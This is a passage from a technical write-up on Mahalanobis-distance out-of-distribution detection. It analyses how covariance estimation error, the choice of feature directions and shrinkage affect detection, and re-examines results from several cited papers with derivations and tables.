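A sample of 5,000 determines the variance along any direction chosen in advance to within about 2%. The eigenvectors of $\hat\Sigma$, however, are chosen using the sample itself. The smallest eigenvalue belongs to the direction in which these particular samples happen to vary least. In 2,000 dimensions there are many possible directions, so it is easy to find one with unusually low variance in the sample, and inverting the matrix gives that direction the largest weight. A second training set from the same class would produce different directions with equally wrong weights.

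### How much separation is lost

The effect on detection follows from these weights. In whitened coordinates, the score of a familiar input is $\sum_i w_i^2/\ell_i$, where $w_i$ is now the coordinate along the $i$-th eigen-direction of the estimated matrix. Given the estimate, this sum has mean $\sum_i 1/\ell_i$ and variance $2\sum_i 1/\ell_i^2$. Under the Marchenko–Pastur law, the average of $1/\ell$ is $1/(1-\gamma)$ and the average of $1/\ell^2$ is $1/(1-\gamma)^3$. So for large $d$,

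$$E[\hat D^2] \approx \frac{d}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat D^2) \approx \frac{2d}{(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

If every weight were inflated by the same factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, the variance would be $2d/(1-\gamma)^2$. The actual variance is larger by another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ because the weights are uneven.

Now let an OOD input have the same covariance but a mean shifted by a whitened distance $\delta$. For Gaussian data, the eigen-directions of the whitened estimate point in random directions, unrelated to the shift. On average the shift therefore receives the average weight and adds $\delta^2/(1-\gamma)$ to the score. Dividing by the standard deviation gives

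$$\frac{\delta^2/(1-\gamma)}{\sqrt{2d/(1-\gamma)^3}} = \frac{\delta^2}{\sqrt{2d}}\,\sqrt{1-\gamma}.$$

Estimating the covariance reduces the separation by the factor $\sqrt{1-\gamma}$. The same factor enters the AUROC formula for a known covariance, which becomes

$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{\delta^2\sqrt{1-\gamma}}{\sqrt{4d+4\delta^2}}\right).$$

The score keeps 95% of its separation with ten samples per feature, 71% with two, and only 30% with 1.1. Separation grows with the square of the shift, so a moderately larger shift makes up for much of the loss. At $\gamma = 0.4$, an OOD cluster must lie about 14% further out to be as detectable as with the true covariance.

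This factor has been in the statistics literature for decades. Bai and Saranadasa (1996), in *Effect of High Dimension*, studied Hotelling's $T^2$ test, which decides whether two groups have the same mean from the squared distance between their averages, measured with the estimated covariance. They let the number of features and the number of samples grow in a fixed ratio. If we write $\delta$ for the whitened difference between the two means in units of its sampling error, the probability that the test detects the difference is approximately

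$$\Phi\left(-\xi + \frac{\delta^2}{\sqrt{2d}}\,\sqrt{1-\gamma}\right),$$

where $\xi$ sets the false-alarm rate (1.645 for 5%). The second term is exactly the separation derived above. Their theorem lets both groups grow, whereas an OOD detector compares a single new input with a large group. Robinson and Latimer (2025), in *Spectrally Robust Covariance Shrinkage for Hotelling's $T^2$ in High Dimensions*, treat this one-input version and name OOD detection for neural classifiers among its uses.

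Bai and Saranadasa also blame the inverse of the covariance matrix. In their simulation with $\gamma = 0.93$, the largest estimated eigenvalue should be about 3,000 times the smallest, although the true eigenvalues are equal. Even at $\gamma = 0.1$, the ratio is 3.7. They compared Hotelling's test with two others that use the ordinary distance between the averages and do not invert the covariance matrix. The power of these two tests does not contain the factor $\sqrt{1-\gamma}$, and both detect more differences than Hotelling's test when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

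However, Bai and Saranadasa found that advantage under the condition that the covariance is "reasonably regular", so that leaving out the inverse loses little signal. In the earlier example with inputs $A$ and $B$, leaving it out would lose all of the signal. The decision to estimate a covariance matrix therefore depends on weighing the sampling error against the information in the correlations.

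When $n$ approaches $d$, the factor $\sqrt{1-\gamma}$ goes to zero. Some estimated variances are then almost zero, and their directions dominate every score. *Optimal Recovery of Mahalanobis Distance in High Dimension* (2019) warns that the sample covariance is a poor estimate in this range and that the distance can fail completely.

With fewer samples than features, $\hat\Sigma$ has no inverse, and detectors usually use the pseudo-inverse instead. This can work better than having $n = d$. For features whose true covariance is the identity matrix, the same calculation with the $n$ nonzero eigenvalues gives a factor of $\sqrt{\gamma-1}/\gamma$ in place of $\sqrt{1-\gamma}$. As $n$ decreases, this factor rises from zero at $n = d$ to one half at $n = d/2$, then falls again. Throwing away half of the training points would therefore improve a detector that has exactly as many samples as features.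 The gain comes from discarding the directions in which the estimated variance was nearly zero. This result does not hold for every covariance matrix, because the pseudo-inverse, unlike the inverse, gives different scores when the features are rescaled.

### A simulation in 2,000 dimensions

Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, tested the score on artificial data, where the Gaussian model holds exactly and only estimation can go wrong. They drew $n$ training points and $n$ test points from a Gaussian with mean zero and identity covariance, fitted a mean and covariance to the training points, and measured how far the points in each set lay from the fitted model.

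With 5,000 points in each set, the test points lay further from the model than the training points did, and this gap grew with the number of features. The gap was even wider with the Minimum Covariance Determinant, an estimator that resists outliers by using the most compact subset of the data. This held even with more than five samples per feature, which is safe by a common rule of thumb. The same type of estimator improved detection on the Breakout frames, but its resistance to outliers widens the gap when samples are scarce.

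Maciejewski and colleagues created OOD data by shifting the mean by 8, either along one axis or spread over half or all of the axes. At $d = 2000$ the choice made no significant difference, as expected when the score depends only on the length of the shift. They measured the separation between two groups with Welch's statistic, the difference between the group means divided by its standard error. Between OOD and familiar test points, the statistic was 39 with $n = 5000$, 95 with $n = 20{,}000$ and 154 with $n = 50{,}000$. Between test and training points, it fell from 708 to 330 and then 204 as $n$ increased. They concluded that larger training samples make OOD inputs much easier to separate from familiar ones.

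A calculation not in their paper supports the figures but not this reading of them. They used unsquared distances, whose standard deviation for familiar test points is about $0.71/(1-\gamma)$. At $n = 5000$, the formulas above give a mean distance of 57.74 for familiar test points and 58.66 for OOD points, with standard deviations of 1.18 and 1.20. If both groups contain 5,000 points, the standard error of the difference is 0.024, and the statistic is 38.6. The same calculation also gives the other two values if the test sets grow to 20,000 and 50,000 points.

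| Training points | $\gamma$ | Welch statistic, reported | Calculated, $n$ test points | Calculated, 5,000 test points | Calculated AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.4 | 39 | 38.6 | 39 | 0.707 |
| 20,000 | 0.1 | 95 | 94.5 | 47 | 0.748 |
| 50,000 | 0.04 | 154 | 154.3 | 49 | 0.755 |
| Unlimited | 0 | – | – | 50 | 0.759 |

The same approach gives gaps of 708, 331 and 204 between test and training points, so the formulas match all six published numbers to within rounding and random variation.

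Welch's statistic measures how certain one can be that two averages differ. It grows with the square root of the number of test points, even if the overlap between the two groups stays the same. If the number of test points had stayed at 5,000, the statistic would have risen only from 39 to 49. The AUROC, which measures overlap, rises from about 0.71 to 0.755 with ten times as much training data, and more data would not lift it above 0.76. The main obstacle in this experiment is the number of features. Not knowing the direction of the shift hurts detection several times as much as having to estimate the covariance.

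The same problem affects a related claim by Maciejewski and colleagues. They report that, with 5,000 training points, the detector recognises OOD inputs only beyond a distance of 62 from the model, and that this limit drops to 50 with 20,000 points. But the fitted model inflates all distances, and it inflates them more when there are fewer points. An OOD cluster needs a true shift of about 17.5 to reach an average score of $62^2$ with 5,000 points, and about 15.8 to reach $50^2$ with 20,000. Measured by true shift, the limit improves by about a tenth rather than a fifth.

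For distant OOD data, estimation error hardly matters. With a shift of 32, they found a clear separation despite the inaccurate model, and the formula gives an AUROC of almost 1 even at $\gamma = 0.4$.

They also repeated the experiment with 20,000 points and correlated features. Half of the familiar features had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, while the OOD features stayed uncorrelated. The statistic for test against training points remained at 330, which fits the theory because the score's distribution does not depend on the true covariance. The statistic for OOD against test points rose from 95 to 1,278, with little of the increase due to the shift. The correlated features have 999 directions in which they vary half as much as the uncorrelated ones. Under the true covariance, this mismatch adds about 1,000 to the average OOD score, while the shift adds at most 128. Unfamiliar inputs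 that break the training data's correlations are therefore far easier to detect than inputs that keep those correlations and differ only by a shift.

The Mahalanobis distance failed most severely in a simulation with two familiar classes of 1,000 training points each and a shared covariance matrix. At 2,000 features, where $n$ equals $d$, its AUROC fell to about 0.5, as the factor $\sqrt{1-\gamma}$ predicts. The AUROC of the Local Outlier Factor, which compares how densely training points surround an input with how densely they surround its neighbours, stayed above 0.8. With 10,000 points per class, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance was closer to that of the Local Outlier Factor.

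This comparison favors the Local Outlier Factor, which uses ordinary distances. The true covariance is the identity matrix, so ordinary distance is already the correct one, and the Mahalanobis detector has to estimate two million numbers it doesn't need. An AUROC above 0.8 is higher than the 0.76 that the Mahalanobis distance would reach with the true covariance, so something besides estimation error probably contributes to the difference. Maciejewski and colleagues also tested real CIFAR features, on which no method was consistently best.

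### How many samples do real detectors have?

The ratio $\gamma$ varies widely between applications. For ImageNet, the table uses 768 features, as in a common vision transformer, and for the CIFAR datasets it uses the networks of Maciejewski and colleagues. The text examples come from *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (Talur, Smirnov and Missault, 2023). The paper uses features from RoBERTa, a language model, to detect requests outside a chatbot's range, given only a few examples of each known type of request. ROSTD and CLINC150 are datasets that include out-of-range requests.

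| Covariance estimate | $d$ | $n$ | $\gamma$ | $\sqrt{1-\gamma}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, shared | 768 | 1.28 million | 0.0006 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet, per class | 768 | about 1,280 | 0.6 | 0.63 |
| CIFAR-10, shared | 2,048 | 50,000 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10, per class | 2,048 | 5,000 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-100, shared | 1,664 | 50,000 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100, per class | 1,664 | 500 | 3.3 | no inverse |
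| CLINC150, 10 examples per class | 768 | 1,500 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| CLINC150, 5 examples per class | 768 | 750 | 1.02 | no inverse |
| ROSTD, 5 examples per class | 768 | 60 | 12.8 | no inverse |

Talur and colleagues tested the effect of the covariance estimate on ROSTD. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on five examples per class, then computed the covariance matrix from different numbers of data points without training the network further. With 60 points, the AUROC was 0.85, and the detector accepted 75% of OOD requests at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. With 30,000 points, the AUROC rose to 0.989 and the share of accepted OOD requests fell to 5%. Most of the gain came within the first 400 points. Evidently, the barely trained network's features already separated the two groups well, but the covariance estimate had hidden this separation. However, the network had not been fine-tuned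 on most of the 30,000 requests, so the number of points may not explain the entire improvement.

The CLINC150 results show that $\gamma$ alone does not predict performance. With five examples per class, there are slightly fewer samples than features, which is close to the point where the score should, in theory, break down for moderate shifts. Yet Talur and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.943 there with the ordinary estimate and the pseudo-inverse, and 0.961 with ten examples. The score can degrade less on real features than on simulated ones if most of the real features' variation lies in far fewer than 768 directions, or if OOD inputs are so far from the in-distribution data that even a much weaker separation is enough. Shrinkage, which pulls the estimated eigenvalues towards a common value, raised the AUROC by nine points on five-example ROSTD but by only half a point on five-example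 CLINC150.

At the other end of the table, sampling error is far too small to explain poor results. The ImageNet network in *OpenOOD v1.5* has 2,048 features, so a shared covariance matrix estimated from the full training set gives $\gamma \approx 0.0016$, and estimation error removes less than 0.1% of the separation. More training images of the same kind would hardly have raised the distance score's low AUROC there.

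## Which feature directions decide the score?

Since sampling error cannot explain the poor ImageNet results, it helps to look at the terms of the eigen-direction formula one by one:

$$D^2(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} t_i, \qquad t_i = \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}, \qquad y_i = u_i^\top (z-\mu).$$

Here $y_i$ is the input's deviation along direction $i$. For familiar inputs, every $t_i$ averages 1, so the ten widest directions of a 512-feature network contribute only 10 to the average score of 512, even if they contain most of the variance. For OOD inputs, the average of $t_i$ is their mean squared deviation along direction $i$, divided by $\lambda_i$. A direction helps detection when this ratio is well above 1 and hurts it when the ratio is below 1. We can't tell which directions will help from the training data alone.

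### Errors in the smallest eigenvalue

Suppose three feature directions have true variances 100, 1 and 0.01. A familiar input $P$ deviates from the mean by $(10, 1, 0.2)$, which is one standard deviation in the first two directions and two in the third. An OOD input $Q$ deviates by $(10, 4, 0.1)$, so it is unusual only in the second direction, where it is four standard deviations from the mean.

| Eigenvalues in use | Score of $P$ (familiar) | Score of $Q$ (OOD) |
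|---|---|---|
| True: 100, 1, 0.01 | 6 | 18 |
| Two largest wrong: 150, 1.5, 0.01 | 5.3 | 12.3 |
| Smallest wrong: 100, 1, 0.001 | 42 | 27 |

$Q$ still has more than twice the score of $P$ after errors of 50 and 0.5 in the larger eigenvalues, but an error of 0.009 in the smallest eigenvalue reverses their order.

A given absolute error matters most for the smallest eigenvalue, because the relative error is largest there. Adding 0.09 to every eigenvalue to make the matrix easier to invert hardly changes the weight of the first direction, but it reduces the weight of the third by nine tenths. Sampling error adds to the problem because it tends to push the smallest estimated eigenvalues below their true values.

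### Directions that classify and directions that detect

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, suspected that the score works because of feature directions that barely matter for classification. They disputed the explanation that Lee and colleagues' derivation suggests, which is that the score works because it uses the same information as the classifier it was derived from. The derivation assumes that the classes share a covariance matrix. But a softmax layer compares feature vectors by their inner products with the class weights, so the classes tend to spread out from the origin like spokes, and such clusters would not share a covariance matrix.

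They tested this with two variants of the score. The partial distance adds up $t_i$ over a chosen set of directions only. The class-agnostic distance (their "marginal" distance) ignores labels and fits one Gaussian to all training features, with global mean $\mu_0$ and total covariance $\Sigma_0$:

$$D_0^2(z) = (z-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} (z-\mu_0).$$

The AUROC values below are for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with the house numbers of SVHN as OOD data. Direction 1 has the largest variance.

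| Score | All 512 directions | Directions 1–9 | Directions 10–512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest class | 0.939 | 0.881 | 0.941 |
| Class-agnostic distance | 0.939 | – | 0.939 |
| Ordinary distance from the mean | 0.893 | – | – |

Leaving out the nine widest directions, which hold about 70% of the variance, does not make detection worse, and neither does leaving out the class labels. Kamoi and Kobayashi also trained a simple linear classifier on parts of the feature vector. It reached 94.1% accuracy with all directions, 94.1% with the first nine and 20.5% with the other 503, where guessing would give 10%. So the narrow directions, which are nearly enough to detect house numbers, are little help in telling the ten classes apart.

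The first nine directions differ between the two experiments because the classification test used the total covariance, while the nearest-class score subtracts class means first. The class-agnostic row is the fair comparison, and it supports the same conclusion.

But this compares nine wide directions with 503 narrow ones, and an AUROC of 0.881 is high for only nine directions. If all directions contributed independently, the average wide direction would separate the two groups more than five times as well as the average narrow one. The experiment shows that the narrow directions are enough to detect house numbers, mainly because there are so many of them, but not that the wide ones carry little signal.

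With input perturbation and combined layers, both tuned on the target OOD set, the class-agnostic score came within one point of the original on all 18 pairs of network and OOD set from the 2018 experiments. Tuning on one OOD set and testing on another gave mixed results. For the ResNet on CIFAR-100 against LSUN, the class-agnostic score had an AUROC of 0.767 and the original 0.434. For the DenseNet on CIFAR-10 against LSUN, the class-agnostic score had an AUROC of 0.930 and the original 0.984.

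Kamoi and Kobayashi also reasoned that if the distance and ODIN use different information, combining them should help. In the twelve transfer tests, adding ODIN to the class-agnostic score raised the AUROC in six, made no difference in four and lowered it in two. Both decreases came from the ResNet on CIFAR-100, where the drop was large (from 0.767 to 0.564 against LSUN).

### Near-OOD inputs and other networks

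*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, by Jie Ren and colleagues, reports the opposite result from a similar analysis. They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as OOD data. The OOD images deviated more than the in-distribution images in the 120 directions of largest variance, but the two groups looked alike on average in the remaining directions.

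The full score had an AUROC of 0.750. Keeping only the 76 widest directions raised it to 0.797, the highest value, but choosing that number required the OOD test data. Removing more and more of the widest directions made detection steadily worse. The class-agnostic distance was as good as the original on house numbers but fell to 0.529, barely above chance.

These findings are compatible if different kinds of OOD data stand out in different feature directions. House numbers differ from CIFAR photographs in many visual respects unrelated to the classes. CIFAR-10 images are the same kind of photograph as CIFAR-100 images but depict different things, so they would likely stand out in the directions that encode class content. This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also used different networks and training sets.

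Which directions decide the score also depends on the network. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz compared several pretrained image networks, with ImageNet as the in-distribution data throughout. For each direction, they measured how much larger $t_i$ was on average for OOD images than for in-distribution images. They then recomputed FPR95 using only the $K$ widest or only the $K$ narrowest directions, for increasing $K$.

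Some networks came close to their best FPR95 with a few high-variance directions, while others needed most of the directions. A vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger relative of ImageNet, did best with mainly low-variance directions. A large average separation did not guarantee good detection. One version of BEiTv2 had stronger separation across many directions than another, but its FPR95 was no better. This can happen because FPR95 depends on the spread of the scores as well as their averages, and when contributions from different directions rise and fall together, their variation doesn't average out in the sum.

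So a fixed rule such as "drop the first nine directions" or "keep the first 120" will not carry over from one network to the next.

### Subtracting a background distance

Ren and colleagues looked for a score that needs no such cutoff. Their relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the class-agnostic distance from the distance to each class:

$$R(z) = \min_k \left[ D_k^2(z) - D_0^2(z) \right],$$

where $D_k^2$ is the usual squared distance to the mean of class $k$ under the shared covariance $\Sigma$. The score is a likelihood ratio in disguise. If $p_k$ is the Gaussian density of class $k$ and $p_0$ that of the single background Gaussian, then

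$$\log \frac{p_k(z)}{p_0(z)} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[ D_k^2(z) - D_0^2(z) \right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{|\Sigma_0|}{|\Sigma|}.$$

The last term is the same for every input and class, so ranking inputs by $R$ is equivalent to ranking them by how much better the best class fits them than the background does. An input no longer scores high just because its features are rare in general.

The paper explains the effect by saying that directions shared by all classes roughly cancel. One can be more exact, with a short calculation that is not in the paper. The total covariance $\Sigma_0$ is the sum of $\Sigma$ and the covariance of the class means. Whiten the features with $\Sigma$ and rotate them so that the axes line up with the spread of the whitened class means. Along axis $i$, the variance within a class is now 1 and the total variance is $1 + b_i$, where $b_i$ is the variance of the class means.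 Measure the input's coordinate $w_i$ and the class mean's coordinate $m_{ki}$ from the global mean. Then

$$D_k^2 - D_0^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \left[ (w_i - m_{ki})^2 - \frac{w_i^2}{1+b_i} \right].$$

If the class means all coincide along some axis, then $b_i = 0$ and $m_{ki} = 0$, so the bracket is exactly zero for any input. Since $K$ class means span at most $K-1$ dimensions, the bracket can be nonzero on at most $K-1$ axes, which is nine for CIFAR-10 and 99 for CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 limit is not far from the 120 directions in which Ren and colleagues saw a difference, although those were eigen-directions of $\Sigma$, which need not match these axes.

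The surviving axes are those a linear classifier would use under this Gaussian model. The relative distance therefore discards most of what Kamoi and Kobayashi found sufficient for detecting house numbers. Moving an input a hundred standard deviations along a cancelled axis would not change its relative distance.

When the signal does lie in the class directions, the relative distance can greatly outperform the plain distance. Ren and colleagues simulated two classes with 1,024 features that differ only in the first one, where their means are $-1$ and $+1$ and the standard deviation is 0.25. The OOD inputs had means of $-3$ and $+3$ in that feature, eight standard deviations from the nearest class. The plain distance had an AUROC of 0.831, close to the 0.834 that the formula for a known covariance gives. The relative distance separated the groups perfectly. It averages about 0 for familiar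 inputs and 56 for OOD inputs, and the other 1,023 features add no noise to it.

On real near-OOD tests, the benefit depends on how the network was trained. The table gives AUROC for some of their results. CLINC is the CLINC150 set of chatbot requests, and the genomics test uses DNA sequences from ten familiar and 60 unfamiliar classes of bacteria. ViT is a vision transformer, CLIP is an image network trained with captions, and BERT is a text model that Ren and colleagues trained on DNA for the genomics test.

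| Network | Familiar / OOD data | Plain distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, from scratch | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 0.749 | 0.810 |
| Wide ResNet, from scratch | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.885 | 0.897 |
| Convolutional network, from scratch | Genomics | 0.531 | 0.690 |
| ViT, pretrained only | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 0.672 | 0.799 |
| CLIP, pretrained only | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 0.714 | 0.818 |
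| BERT, pretrained only | CLINC | 0.755 | 0.920 |
| ViT, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 0.944 | 0.931 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | CLINC | 0.979 | 0.976 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | Genomics | 0.559 | 0.720 |

The relative distance helps most with networks that have not been fine-tuned on the classes in question. After fine-tuning, the plain distance is usually as good or slightly better, except in genomics. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning removes many of the features that do not distinguish classes, which leaves less for the relative distance to cancel. Even where the relative distance does best, other scores can come close, as the softmax probability did with 0.801 on the first test in the table.

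In the genomics experiment, the plain distance's AUROC also fell, from 0.662 to 0.531 between training steps 50,000 and 500,000, while the classifier's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%. The relative distance improved along with accuracy and then levelled off.

Janiak and colleagues found the same dependence on fine-tuning when ImageNet was the familiar data, with the largest gains in pretrained networks that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet. Across twelve networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, the plain and relative distances both averaged an FPR95 of 37.2%. With 1,000 classes and 768 features, the class means can differ along every axis, so no axis's contribution has to cancel exactly.

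### Scoring the low-variance subspace separately

A different approach keeps the narrow directions but changes how they enter the score. The simplest version uses principal component analysis, which describes each feature vector by its coordinates along the $r$ widest directions. Rebuilding the vector from those coordinates leaves a squared reconstruction error of

$$E_r(z) = \sum_{i>r} y_i^2.$$

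Like a partial Mahalanobis distance, the reconstruction error sums squared deviations along the narrow directions, but it doesn't divide them by the eigenvalues. A badly estimated smallest eigenvalue therefore can't distort it if the directions are right. In the three-direction example with $r = 1$, the familiar input $P$ has an error of 1.04 and the OOD input $Q$ an error of 16.01. With $r = 2$, the errors are 0.04 and 0.01. The score now misses $Q$ because $Q$'s large deviation lies in the part that the reconstruction preserves.

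*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares its method with ViM, a detector built around the length of this residual. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, ViM had an average AUROC of 0.839 over six OOD sets, compared with 0.684 for the plain Mahalanobis distance. On a vision transformer the two were nearly equal (0.942 and 0.943). Across the twelve networks compared by Janiak and colleagues, ViM had a slightly worse average FPR95 than the plain distance (38.2% against 37.2%), so its large advantage on the ResNet-50 is not typical.

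Guo and colleagues worry that outliers in the training data inflate the variance along some directions and so hide OOD inputs that deviate there. Their remedy changes the covariance matrix for every test input:

1. Scale all feature vectors to length 1, and compute the class means $\mu_c$ and the shared covariance $\Sigma$.
2. For a test input with features $f$, find $f_r$, the part of $f$ that lies in the low-variance subspace.
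3. Replace the covariance with $\tilde\Sigma(f) = \Sigma - f_r f_r^\top$.
4. Compute the distance to each class mean with $\tilde\Sigma(f)^{-1}$ and keep the smallest.

They confine the change to the low-variance subspace so as not to disturb the directions that hold class information. The stated aim is to shrink the variance along the input's own direction, which should make the distance more sensitive there. Whether it does depends on $p = f_r^\top \Sigma^{-1} f_r$. The standard formula for inverting a matrix after such a change gives

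$$\tilde D_c^2 = D_c^2 + \frac{\left((f-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} f_r\right)^2}{1-p}.$$

For $p < 1$ the distance grows, as intended. But Guo and colleagues report that $p$ is far above 1 on real features, which makes the added term negative. The altered matrix then assigns a negative variance to some direction, so it is no longer a valid covariance matrix. They recognise that this could make the squared distance negative, and prove that for $p > 1$ this cannot happen if $(s-1)^2 \leq (p-1)(q-1)$, where $a = \mu_c - (f - f_r)$, $q = a^\top\Sigma^{-1}a$ and $s = f_r^\top\Sigma^{-1}a$.

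The formula suggests that the method may work by removing most of the low-variance directions' contribution to the score, which is the reverse of its stated aim. For large $p$, the update removes nearly all of the whitened deviation along $f_r$. Suppose that the low-variance subspace consists of eigen-directions of $\Sigma$ and that the class means have no component in it. The subspace then contributes $p$ to the score before the update and $-p/(p-1)$, or about $-1$, afterwards. Real class means do have some component there, so this is a limiting case, and Guo and colleagues did not test the explanation.

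The method beats the plain distance by a wide margin on several networks. The table shows the average AUROC over six OOD sets and includes intermediate versions of the method from the ablation study.

| Network and training set | Plain distance | Unit-length features, no update | Update in all directions | Update in low-variance subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.859 | 0.952 | 0.962 | 0.968 |
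| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.776 | 0.895 | 0.922 | 0.924 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.684 | 0.825 | 0.819 | 0.874 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 0.943 | 0.925 | 0.942 | 0.943 |

For the DenseNet and the ResNet-50, scaling the features to length 1 produces roughly three quarters or more of the total gain. The versions in the last two columns also switch to the within-class covariance. No version uses that covariance without the update, which further complicates the comparison. The clearest evidence for the new idea comes from the ResNet-50, where restricting the update to the low-variance subspace raised the AUROC from 0.819 to 0.874 and cut FPR95 from 60.5% to 51.8%. On the vision transformer, the complete method did not improve on the plain distance.

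### When whitening hides the signal

Because the score weights all whitened directions equally, it can do worse than the ordinary distance when OOD inputs deviate mostly along high-variance directions, even with the exact covariance. Suppose 768-dimensional features have variance 100 in ten directions and variance 1 in the rest, and the OOD inputs are shifted by four standard deviations along one direction.

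| Direction of the shift | AUROC, Mahalanobis distance | AUROC, ordinary distance |
|---|---|---|
| One of the ten wide directions | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| One of the 758 narrow directions | 0.61 | 0.51 |

The ordinary distance gives almost no weight to the narrow directions, which helps in the first case, where they contain noise, and hurts in the second, where they contain the signal. The Mahalanobis distance gives the same mediocre result in both cases.

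In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) measured this effect on unusual features. He ran each input through a transformer once normally and 25 times with some of its attention heads (components that mix information between parts of the input) switched off. He summarized the changes in the output as 77 numbers, such as how far the feature vector moved and how close it came to the class means, and applied a Mahalanobis score to them.

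If OOD inputs differ from familiar ones by a mean shift $\Delta$, direction $i$ contributes $(u_i^\top\Delta)^2$ to the shift's ordinary squared length and $(u_i^\top\Delta)^2/\lambda_i$ to its squared Mahalanobis length. In four settings that Balachandran examined, the tenth of the directions with the largest variance held between 86% and 94% of the ordinary squared length, and the tenth with the smallest variance held at most 0.5%. But the smallest-variance tenth accounted for 9% to 27% of the squared Mahalanobis length.

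To test whether whitening did harm, he blended the covariance matrix step by step into a multiple of the identity, which turns the Mahalanobis distance into the ordinary one. Replacing the matrix completely improved the AUROC in four of six settings, with the largest gain from 0.830 to 0.907. It made detection worse in the other two, in one case lowering the AUROC from 0.838 to 0.808. Those two results count against the idea that whitening never helps.

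The 77 numbers also don't represent last-layer features well. In most of his tests, a Mahalanobis distance on the ordinary features did better than one on the 77 numbers. Kamoi and Kobayashi's house-number result also conflicts with his result on the 77 numbers, since whitening raised their AUROC from 0.893 to 0.939.

Balachandran also compared the Mahalanobis distance with a linear classifier trained on labelled OOD examples, using ordinary last-layer features for both. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as OOD data, the linear classifier reached an AUROC of 0.953 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.589. With a vision transformer, the gap was much smaller (0.977 against 0.919). The ResNet's features contained a direction that separates the two datasets, but finding it took labelled OOD examples, which a detector normally does not have.

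## Which covariance estimators help when data are scarce?

Suppose a chatbot must recognise 12 types of request and its builder has five examples of each. RoBERTa turns these into 60 vectors of 768 features. Sixty points can vary in at most 59 independent directions around their mean, so the estimated variance is zero in at least 709 directions and the covariance matrix has no inverse.

The pseudo-inverse, the usual substitute for the inverse, ignores directions that the training examples did not span. As the estimated variance along a direction approaches zero, the direction's weight grows without limit, but at exactly zero variance the weight is 0. An input that differs from its class mean only along the ignored directions therefore scores 0, which marks it as maximally familiar. With 60 examples, those directions make up 92% of the feature space.

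### Why the error can peak near n = d

As noted earlier, a detector with $n = d$ can do worse than one with half as many samples, because the last directions that the samples reach have tiny estimated variances. For features whose true covariance is the identity, the nonzero estimated eigenvalues lie roughly between $(\sqrt\gamma-1)^2$ and $(\sqrt\gamma+1)^2$, although they should all equal 1. With 768 features, this gives:

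| Samples $n$ | $\gamma$ | Smallest nonzero eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 12.8 | 6.6 | 21 | 3 |
| 384 | 2 | 0.17 | 5.8 | 34 |
| 700 | 1.1 | 0.002 | 4.2 | 1,900 |
| 960 | 0.8 | 0.011 | 3.6 | 320 |
| 7,680 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 1.7 | 4 |

With 60 samples, the estimate overstates every nonzero variance by a factor of 7 to 21. A common factor does not change how inputs are ranked, and the remaining threefold difference means the score weights the few directions it uses fairly evenly. With 700 samples, it uses 91% of the directions but weights some about 1,900 times as heavily as others, so random variation in the sample determines the result. Once $n$ exceeds $d$, the smallest eigenvalue moves away from zero again. Error in least-squares regression also peaks near $n = d$ for the same reason, a pattern known there as double descent.

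The peak is easy to derive but harder to find in real features. Talur and colleagues varied the number of points used to estimate the covariance on ROSTD and mention no dip around 768. They also trained on ten examples per class from CLINC150 and varied the number of classes, so that $n$ passed $d$ at 77 classes. They report no spike there either, only that the pseudo-inverse gradually caught up with shrinkage.

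Adding classes in that second experiment also makes the task harder. Going from 3 to 20 classes reduced the distance from an OOD request to the nearest class mean by 20%, and using all 150 classes reduced it by 37%. Such changes could obscure a peak.

### Linear shrinkage

Linear shrinkage mixes the estimated covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix:

$$\hat\Sigma_\rho = (1-\rho)\,\hat\Sigma + \rho\, m I, \qquad m = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}{d}.$$

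Here $m$ is the average estimated eigenvalue, and the strength $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1. The eigenvectors stay the same, and each eigenvalue $\ell$ becomes $(1-\rho)\ell + \rho m$. Eigenvalues above $m$ fall and those below it rise, but their sum does not change. A zero eigenvalue becomes $\rho m$, so the matrix is invertible for any positive $\rho$.

For the chatbot with 60 examples, the 59 nonzero eigenvalues average $13m$ before shrinkage. Shrinkage with $\rho = 0.1$ lowers that average to $11.8m$ and raises the 709 zero eigenvalues to $0.1m$. A squared deviation outside the span of the training examples then counts roughly 118 times as much as one inside it, whereas the pseudo-inverse gave it no weight. The shrunken score therefore mostly measures how far an input lies from the subspace that the training examples occupy, which makes it close to a reconstruction error.

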